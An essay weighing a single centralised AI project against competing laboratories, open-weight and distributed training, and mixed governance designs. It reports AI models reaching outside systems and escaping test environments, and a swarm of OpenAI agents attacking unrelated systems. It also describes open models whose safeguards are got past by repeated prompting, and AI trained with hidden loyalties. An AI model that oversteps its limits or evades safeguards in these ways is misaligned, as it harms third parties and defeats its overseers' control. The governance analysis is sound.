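They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. They argue first that a merged project would have more chips, money and researchers than any separate laboratory, and that no other Western developer could match its systems. It would also lose one reason to behave well. Its customers would have nowhere else to go, so it wouldn't have to persuade them that its models serve them and aren't biased towards its own interests.

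If a single project developed frontier AI, everyone else would get less access to strong AI. Companies sell their best models partly because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals. A project without rivals could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to give people abilities that humans have never had, so losing access to those systems would be much worse than losing a good chatbot. Businesses, newspapers and foreign governments would have to deal with the project while using much weaker tools than it had.

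A single project would also grow closer to the government. Any company that builds AGI will probably work with Washington, but the president has limited time and could give more of it to one project than to any of five companies. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources. The state and the project would become less independent of each other, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

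Abuse would also be easier to detect with several laboratories. Somebody might train an AI system with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but really served one person or group. Detecting this takes rare technical skill, and if the laboratories merged into one project, most of the people with that skill would work for it. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would then need only the people who ran the project. If there were five laboratories, the president would have to win over or seize all of them, or risk that one would expose the plan or give the opposition equally strong AI.

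Choosing good people to run the project wouldn't fully solve this. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues that people behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are, and that power corrupts by removing this dependence. An organisation that expects to gain great power may also attract people who want it for themselves. Even if its leaders stayed kind, everyone else would still depend on their goodwill.

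The essay also points out that a few projects could collude, and that even three would leave a lot of power in a few hands. This is a problem for the case for competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic could come to own most of the world's AI compute without merging. Competition doesn't guarantee quick access to the best models either. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June. It had a safety reason for the delay, and a monopoly could give the same reason for a much longer delay.

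Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, objected to this kind of control in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026): "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Having five closed laboratories instead of one would do little to meet Mistral's objection.

### Could a single project have checks built in?

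A supporter of centralisation can reply that the founders of a single project could design it to limit its own power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest some limits themselves. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could restrict the project's right to make money, lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. It could also require the project to be open about its capabilities and risks.

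Hadshar and Davidson answer that these checks would be a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse than competition is to escape. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good models, whatever its managers want, whereas a monopoly that stops has broken a rule that somebody must be strong enough to enforce. They ask what, concretely, would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and they had not seen a plan they thought was nearly robust enough.

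This argument works well against legal limits such as a ban on lobbying, but less well against MacAskill's international project, which would divide the encrypted weights among nine countries and let each of them shut down the data centres. If one government broke the rules, the others would have the physical means to stop it. An all-American project could copy part of this by giving keys to Congress and the courts, but those keyholders would be subject to the government they were supposed to restrain.

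Competition could also end if one company used AI to automate its own research and got so far ahead that nobody could resist it. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of how the leading company trains and uses its models. They would also require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. A powerful company could ignore these policies, so part of Hadshar and Davidson's objection to a single project also applies to their own remedies. But as long as rivals survive, they have the expertise to notice a breach and a strong reason to complain.

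### Why they lean against centralisation

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call the question very unclear and say nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They fear that a small group could seize permanent control, and that even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what future to build. They expect the benefits of centralising to be modest, because China would respond and the American government could regulate and secure several companies instead.

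They list ways in which they could be wrong. Regulation might fail, since it is hard to write good rules for an unfamiliar danger. China might lack the chips to speed up, or somebody might find a convincing way to keep a single project accountable. Their estimate of the danger from AI itself probably matters most. They put the chance of doom from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the whole argument about power and still want a single project, if it would make that disaster less likely.

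They also reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable and that people should therefore concentrate on doing it well. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Antitrust law discourages monopoly, and a government with military interests can pursue them through defence contracts without merging the developers. They think choosing between one project and several matters less than designing and governing either arrangement well.

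### The race to the top

Anthropic makes a bolder case for competition, claiming that a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful too. Its list of company values in *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes "Ignite a race to the top on safety". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic tries to do this by publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt and sharing detailed analyses of risk so that the public can judge them.

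Laboratories also compete for staff. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect with customers and the media. He says that a race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but he admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

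*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange from October 2026 in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI challenged Anthropic's record. Calvin listed nine complaints, including $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the removal of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money, and said that the Mythos delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. He said some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, but defended the change to the commitments as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

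The Center for AI Safety organised a broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while it "races to build it first". It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its pledges and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also says that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

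The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, founders of campaigns to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop presumably object to different things, so the number of signatories is better evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic than of agreement about how to organise AI development.

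Anthropic's sacrifices are decent evidence that it means what it says, but the race to the top is a claim about what other companies do. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Between its last two rounds of safety grading, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. A ranking can't show whether the whole field improved, and Meta may have changed for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

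The opposite process is also plausible. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. A company can copy a testing method or a risk report fairly cheaply, and may win recruits by doing so. A long pause is expensive, and a rival that doesn't pause gains ground. So the race to the top probably works better for tests and reports than for slowing down, which is what supporters of a single programme want most. Amodei now asks for legislation to control the pace of frontier AI, so he doesn't seem to think a good example is enough either.

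### More projects, more chances of a disaster

Critics of competition also argue that, even if nobody hurried, more projects would mean more attempts to build AGI, each of which might produce a system that escapes human control. If each project independently had a 20% chance of producing such a system, the chance that at least one of five projects would do so is about 67%. If one dangerous system can do irreparable harm, a safe one built three months earlier may not help much.

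The number of organisations is only a rough guide to the number of attempts, though. A single programme that trained five generations of models might take the same risk five times. But its leaders could stop after the first bad sign, whereas five companies would all have to agree to stop. The risks also aren't independent in practice. Laboratories that use similar methods may succeed or fail together, in which case extra projects add less danger than they would if the risks were independent.

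Supporters of competition can use the same numbers. With five projects, the chance that at least one builds a safe system is over 99.9%, compared with 80% for a single project. A laboratory that succeeded could share its method, use its AI to check other systems, or show that safety is possible, leaving its rivals no excuse for building unsafe systems. Critics doubt that a company would give away such valuable knowledge.

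Which figure matters more depends on whether safe systems can contain a dangerous one. They may well be able to do so while AI is only moderately powerful. If AI learns to design weapons that kill faster than anyone can respond, a single failure could outweigh any number of successes.

A government could limit the number of attempts without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Some critics say that rules this strict amount to centralisation, and the body would have great power to block training. But it wouldn't own or sell the models, and a president who wanted to misuse the strongest AI would still have to get it from one of several companies.

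## The case for distributed research

Supporters of distributed research object that a few closed laboratories would still decide what everybody else may do with AI. They use the term for three different proposals. In the first, developers publish their methods and let the public download model weights. In the second, many computer owners train one model together over the internet. In the third, a large collection of specialised services provides general ability, so nobody builds a single general system. People can support one proposal without the others. Most open-weight models are each trained in a single company's data centres, and a closed company can split a training run between several of its own sites.

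### What people can do with a copy

A hospital that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, so no patient data has to leave the building. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this among the benefits of open weights. The hospital can also adapt the model to its own work, pay only for computing, and keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a company that sells access can change or withdraw its model at any time. If the hospital uses an outside host instead and the price rises, it can take the same weights to another host.

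This independence matters most where no large company expects to make money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. These examples are good evidence that distributed groups can adapt AI to local needs, but the models are small and specialised, so they don't show that such groups could reach the frontier.

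Open models also tend to be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 in computing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model did worse, so its price advantage is smaller than it looks.

Outsiders can study the internals of an open-weight model, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

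Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says that Marin, a project of the research organisation Open Athena, put the design, data and predicted results of its largest run online while the run was still going. An earlier Marin model came within 1% of the team's preregistered prediction. Readers can check Marin's forecast and, if it was wrong, look for the step that failed, whereas they have to trust a closed laboratory's announcement that a method worked as planned.

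### How far behind the open models are

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the first date on which a closed model reached an open model's score and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's index of progress over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

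The lag drops with each strong open release and then grows by a day every day, so an average is more informative than a single date. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. The rule was generous, since an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled test results. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models don't seem to be closing the general gap.

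The lag also depends on the skill being tested. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

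These figures probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models. A constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in ability if AI as a whole is improving faster. However, open models have become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the model that caused such excitement in January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

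### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because people can copy them and run them where nobody is watching. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but somebody with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

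Anthropic's researchers had similar results with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but there is also outside evidence that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI used it to study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and it produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

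Defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and the lag gives them time to prepare. The partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything comparable. This works fairly well for software because programmers can fix it in days or weeks, though the Firefox attacks show that a fix protects users only once they install it. A few months' warning would help much less against a new virus if a vaccine took a year to make and distribute.

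Another reply is that critics should count only the harm a release adds. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, publishing the weights changes little. This argument is persuasive for weak models, but less so for GLM-5.3 if Anthropic is right that the closed alternatives resisted the same attacks.

Developers might also keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, which relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

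Releasing a model is also valuable because it is permanent. No company or government can take the model away from a hospital that uses it, or from a criminal. The case for release is therefore good only when people could survive and repair the worst likely misuse. Developers have to judge this before they publish, but they may discover what a model can do only afterwards.

### Who pays for open models

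Companies, mostly Chinese, rather than volunteers pay for most of the leading open-weight models. Among American companies, Amazon released Ergo, and Google and OpenAI have published the weights of smaller models while selling access to their best ones.

Amazon rents out computers, so it can profit when customers need somewhere to run a good free model. For a developer that is behind, free weights attract users who would never have paid for its product, and they put pressure on the leaders' prices. Free weights can also help a Chinese company win foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why Meta released its model weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, and he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's closed system.

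A company's reasons for releasing open models can disappear when its position changes. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through interfaces their developers control. A company that has caught up can earn more by charging for access. This weakens the claim that no single owner controls open AI, because a few companies decide whether the next strong open model appears. However, they can't withdraw the models they have already released.

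Some money comes from donors and governments. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, gave Marin the computing power for its largest training run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin had ten full-time staff when the run began. Open Athena argues that unless outside scientists have AI they can inspect and experiment on, the science of AI will take place mainly inside private companies.

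Models can also be trained on public supercomputers. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model this way and released the weights, data and training code. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on shared European machines. People had considered this unfeasible, partly because the links between the chips were too slow.

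Marin's model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pre-training finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters in use by the number of tokens and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴. So a small team with a large gift came within a factor of three of a major commercial developer, at least in pre-training. Marin's total was still far below those of the leading closed models of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates, which it marks as speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 27 and 200 times Marin's total.

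### Training one model on distant machines

Groups without a rich donor might pool the computers they already have. The main obstacle is slow communication between them. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, calculates how the weights should change, and shares the result before any chip takes the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says the chips exchange these updates several times a second. Over a home internet connection, one exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

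Newer methods let each participant work alone for longer and then send much less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, in rounds that worked as follows:

1. All participants begin with the same weights, θ.
2. Each participant takes 30 training steps on its own share of the text without contacting anyone, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
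3. It calculates the change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and adds 95% of eᵣ, the material left over from earlier rounds.
4. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to two bits. Whatever it doesn't send becomes the new eᵣ.
5. Everyone downloads the chosen contributions, averages them and subtracts the average from θ, so that all the copies match again.

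Each number sent takes two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so 64 numbers take 896 bits. The full block would take 131,072 bits at the usual 32 bits per number, about 146 times as much. Since participants exchange updates once every 30 steps, total traffic is roughly 4,400 times lower than if they sent everything after every step. This doesn't discard too much, because eᵣ stores the leftovers, and a small change that recurs builds up there until it is large enough to send. In practice, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

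Anybody with suitable hardware could join, so the project also needed protection against cheating. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked that the contribution improved the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which helped to catch copied work. At least 70 participants took part, with about 17 contributing to an average round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the project was more accessible to small companies and well-equipped laboratories than to people at home.

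Home computers did most of the training in Agora, a system from the company Pluralis. Each machine held one of seven sections of the model and passed compressed results to a machine with the next section. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, and the system rerouted work when machines dropped out. Agora got 63% as much training from its computing power as a central cluster would have. Pluralis still ran the services that admitted new machines and saved the model's progress, so the project was not fully decentralised.

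| Model | Where training took place | Parameters | Tokens | Operations, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Mostly home computers, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | Approved participants, over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Open participation, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
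| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI's rented data centres | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's data centres | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The first three totals use the same rule of thumb as Marin's, and the last two are Epoch AI's estimates. Each total depends on how much text the model learns from as well as on its number of parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025), for example, describes a method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow links, but that doesn't necessarily make its run larger than Covenant-72B's.

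Covenant-72B was competitive with centrally trained models of its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison supports the distributed training method, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so a similar score still leaves Covenant-72B far from the frontier.

Training Grok 4 took roughly 1,000 times as many operations as training Covenant-72B. To match it in the same time and with the same efficiency, the Covenant project would have needed around 150,000 B200 chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training runs over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate they would reach Grok 4's size in a little over two years, but the frontier is growing too. Finding and paying the owners of enough chips now looks harder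 than connecting the chips. Epoch AI considers a frontier run over the internet technically feasible but thinks its organisers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

Groups that can't afford frontier training can adapt somebody else's model or wait. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Waiting may suit groups that only want a good tool, but those that want to influence how the most powerful systems behave will always be too late.

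Large developers may gain from the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that split training between their own sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run across a dozen sites with ten gigawatts of power, several times the power planned for the largest single sites, though it expects developers to enlarge single sites first. More efficient communication between sites may therefore help the leading companies escape local power shortages and leave them as far ahead as before.

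If community training did reach the frontier, it would be harder to regulate. Regulators can inspect a handful of companies, but a training run with thousands of owners in many countries has no obvious person to license or stop. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022), Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, who work for a blockchain company, expect wider participation to improve safety and propose giving contributors binding votes on what to build. They also admit that any voter asked to judge a dangerous discovery could leak it, and that one person could vote through many accounts.

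Distributed training could make a model easier to withdraw than an ordinary open-weight release. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design in which participants train and run a model together, but none has all the weights. While the model runs, the system keeps changing the pieces in ways that cancel out, so pieces copied at different times don't fit together. If enough participants left, the model would stop. But users couldn't run a private copy or keep the model permanently, which is why many of them want open weights.

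### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned the assumption that general AI has to be one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job and together can do almost anything. Some would develop new services. For example, a company that needed a tool for checking bridge designs might use one service to write the program, another to train it and a third to test it, with engineers approving the result.

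Drexler thought using many separate services could be safer than building a single agent with long-term goals. Each service could have a narrow task, a fixed budget and a stopping point. Services from different developers could check one another, and users could replace one supplier without replacing the rest. Nobody would need to hand all the planning to a system that might resist correction.

However, people often want to delegate a whole job. A single agent that plans, writes, tests and corrects a program saves its user the trouble of coordinating four services, so customers may prefer it even if it is harder to control. Current development only partly supports Drexler. Businesses divide work between AI agents, but many of those agents run on the same few general models. If two services share a model, one may miss the other's mistake for the same reason the other made it, and customers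 of both still depend on the company that owns the model.

A group of limited AI systems can be dangerous even when each one is safe on its own. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills. Suppose one agent can find a weakness in a bank's software, another can write code and a third can move money. Testing each agent alone might reveal nothing alarming, but the agents could rob the bank together.

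Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade and cooperate inside controlled markets, with limits on their contact with the outside world. Agents would have identities and reputations, auditors could trace their transactions, and people could intervene if the agents collectively began to behave dangerously. Somebody would have to write the market's rules and keep out agents that broke them, so even an open network of services built by thousands of independent groups would need a central authority for safety.

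## The case for mixed arrangements

A mixed arrangement centralises some stages of AI development and leaves others to competition or open sharing. Most supporters of these designs think rivalry does the most harm while developers are training a more capable model, because a developer that stops to look for dangers may lose its lead. Competition to sell the best AI tutor or legal assistant is much less dangerous, and it keeps prices down. A government could therefore place the dangerous stage under one body or one set of rules and let companies compete over everything else.

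| Design | Who trains frontier models? | Who sells them? | Who can stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders around the world | The same companies | The host government, or a company's own board |
| Training-only project | One supervised project | Several companies that adapt its models | The project's leaders and the government above them |
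| White House Accord | Competing companies | The same companies | Each company, for itself only |
| Legislated pacing | Competing companies | The same companies | The government, within limits set by law |
| Genesis Mission | Its partner companies, independently of the mission | The same companies | Nobody in the mission, which can only end its own projects |

### Companies that the whole world can buy into

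In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. The host government, which he mostly assumes is the United States, would set the safety rules. It could block a product, or halt work on stronger models until a company met its standards. In exchange, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Even China could invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country.

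Bostrom's main reason is that property law already exists and mostly works. A treaty for a joint AGI project could take years to negotiate, and nobody could be sure that governments would keep to it once the stakes rose. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose any attempt to seize the company, and a rival country that owned a large share of it would lose money if it sabotaged the work.

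Investors might still doubt the government's promises. Bostrom thinks AGI companies would be tempting targets, since they could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments joint control of an off switch. Each government would regularly send a message signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine keyholders and a minimum of four messages, any six governments could shut the computers down, but five could not. An American government that had seized the data centres on its own soil could perhaps remove the switch eventually, so the keys might delay a seizure without preventing it.

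Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or for its founders. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to spread widely. But concentrated control is a realistic worry, because a few people kept control of Alphabet and Meta after the public could buy shares.

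He also argues that his model is fairer than a national programme, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national AGI project equally and everybody else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and the coefficient doesn't show who gains. A poor American would own part of the national project but probably no shares in the company, while a rich investor in Singapore would be in the opposite position. Taxes on the company's profits could help people who own no shares, though most of the money would go to the host country.

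### How it compares with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom objects that a Manhattan Project for AGI would shut out 95.8% of humanity, cost taxpayers a great deal and put the technology in the hands of the security services. Under his own proposal, a company and a government would each have enough power to restrain the other. A CERN for AGI would include more countries, but it would also need a lot of public money, and he doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could protect its models from theft.

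Intelsat comes closest to what he wants. Its members invested, received a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. He would add private investors, who could join without waiting for a treaty and would have their own reasons to protect the company from its host country. He concedes that other countries might prefer Intelsat's model, because a partnership of governments could look more legitimate than a foreign company and might spare them American tax on their profits.

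None of these models would eliminate rivals by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies built a competing satellite system, Intersputnik. China would probably keep its own AI developers even if it held shares in an American one. Bostrom hopes only that a stake would make China somewhat less desperate to win. MacAskill's international project would deal with rivals more directly, through bans and trade sanctions.

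Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, which is the most serious gap in his model. Several companies would race much as they do now unless regulation restrained them, and he leaves the details of that regulation out of his paper. A single company could slow down more safely. But to create it, the government might have to subsidise it, deny chips to its competitors and let it buy those competitors, which would bring back most of the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson fear. Bostrom adds that if AI advanced very fast, officials couldn't write regulations in time and would have to work with the company day by day. Working more closely with the government would make foreign investors less likely to believe that the company was independent.

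### One trainer and many sellers

Another proposal would divide the industry by stage of work. One closely supervised project would do the largest pre-training runs and check the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could do only the post-training this work required, for example to turn a model into an assistant for its own researchers. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and assess the safety of particular uses.

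Hadshar and Davidson suggested competition between sellers as one way to limit a central project's power. A hospital that disliked one supplier could go to another. A project that sold nothing to the public couldn't charge it monopoly prices, and wouldn't have huge profits to spend on lobbying. Since no other Western developer could use more compute for pre-training, the project could pause without losing its lead to one of them, although China could still catch up.

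But the ban on selling would reduce the project's income more than its power. Its staff would have the strongest models before anyone else and could use them for their own research. A president could misuse the models even if the project sold nothing. Even people who like the idea are unsure whether anyone could reliably limit the project.

It also isn't clear what the companies would receive. If they got the weights, a thief could target at least six organisations instead of one. If the project kept the weights and let companies adapt models on its computers, it could favour some and cut off others. A regulator could require equal terms, as regulators often do when competing electricity suppliers share one grid, but it would need staff who understood the models well enough to notice unfair treatment.

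The line between training and adapting is also blurry, because post-training can add a lot of ability. Companies free to do as much of it as they liked might race to turn a fairly safe base model into a dangerous one, but if the project did nearly all of it, they would have little left to compete over. A workable rule would probably have to limit the compute each company used for post-training, and somebody would have to keep revising the limit as methods changed.

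### What competitors can do together

Laboratories can also agree to centralise some of their work and otherwise stay independent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how they can test one another's models, report accidents, exchange safety methods, lend computing power for safety research, write common standards, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that joint testing would catch faults that a laboratory misses in its own models, and that laboratories that depend on one another's caution have less reason to be reckless.

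Some competing developers already cooperate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have voluntarily agreed to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and ordered federal agencies to do the same.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

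1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems or got out of test environments, including four cases at Anthropic.

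The extra layers could make it harder for managers to ignore bad news. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who had reports from an outside auditor would have had less excuse to miss those warnings.

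But nobody outside a company can use the accord to stop a training run or a release. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The companies also didn't agree to slow down, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race its competitors.

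### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Seventeen days before the signing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for exactly that. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

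Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

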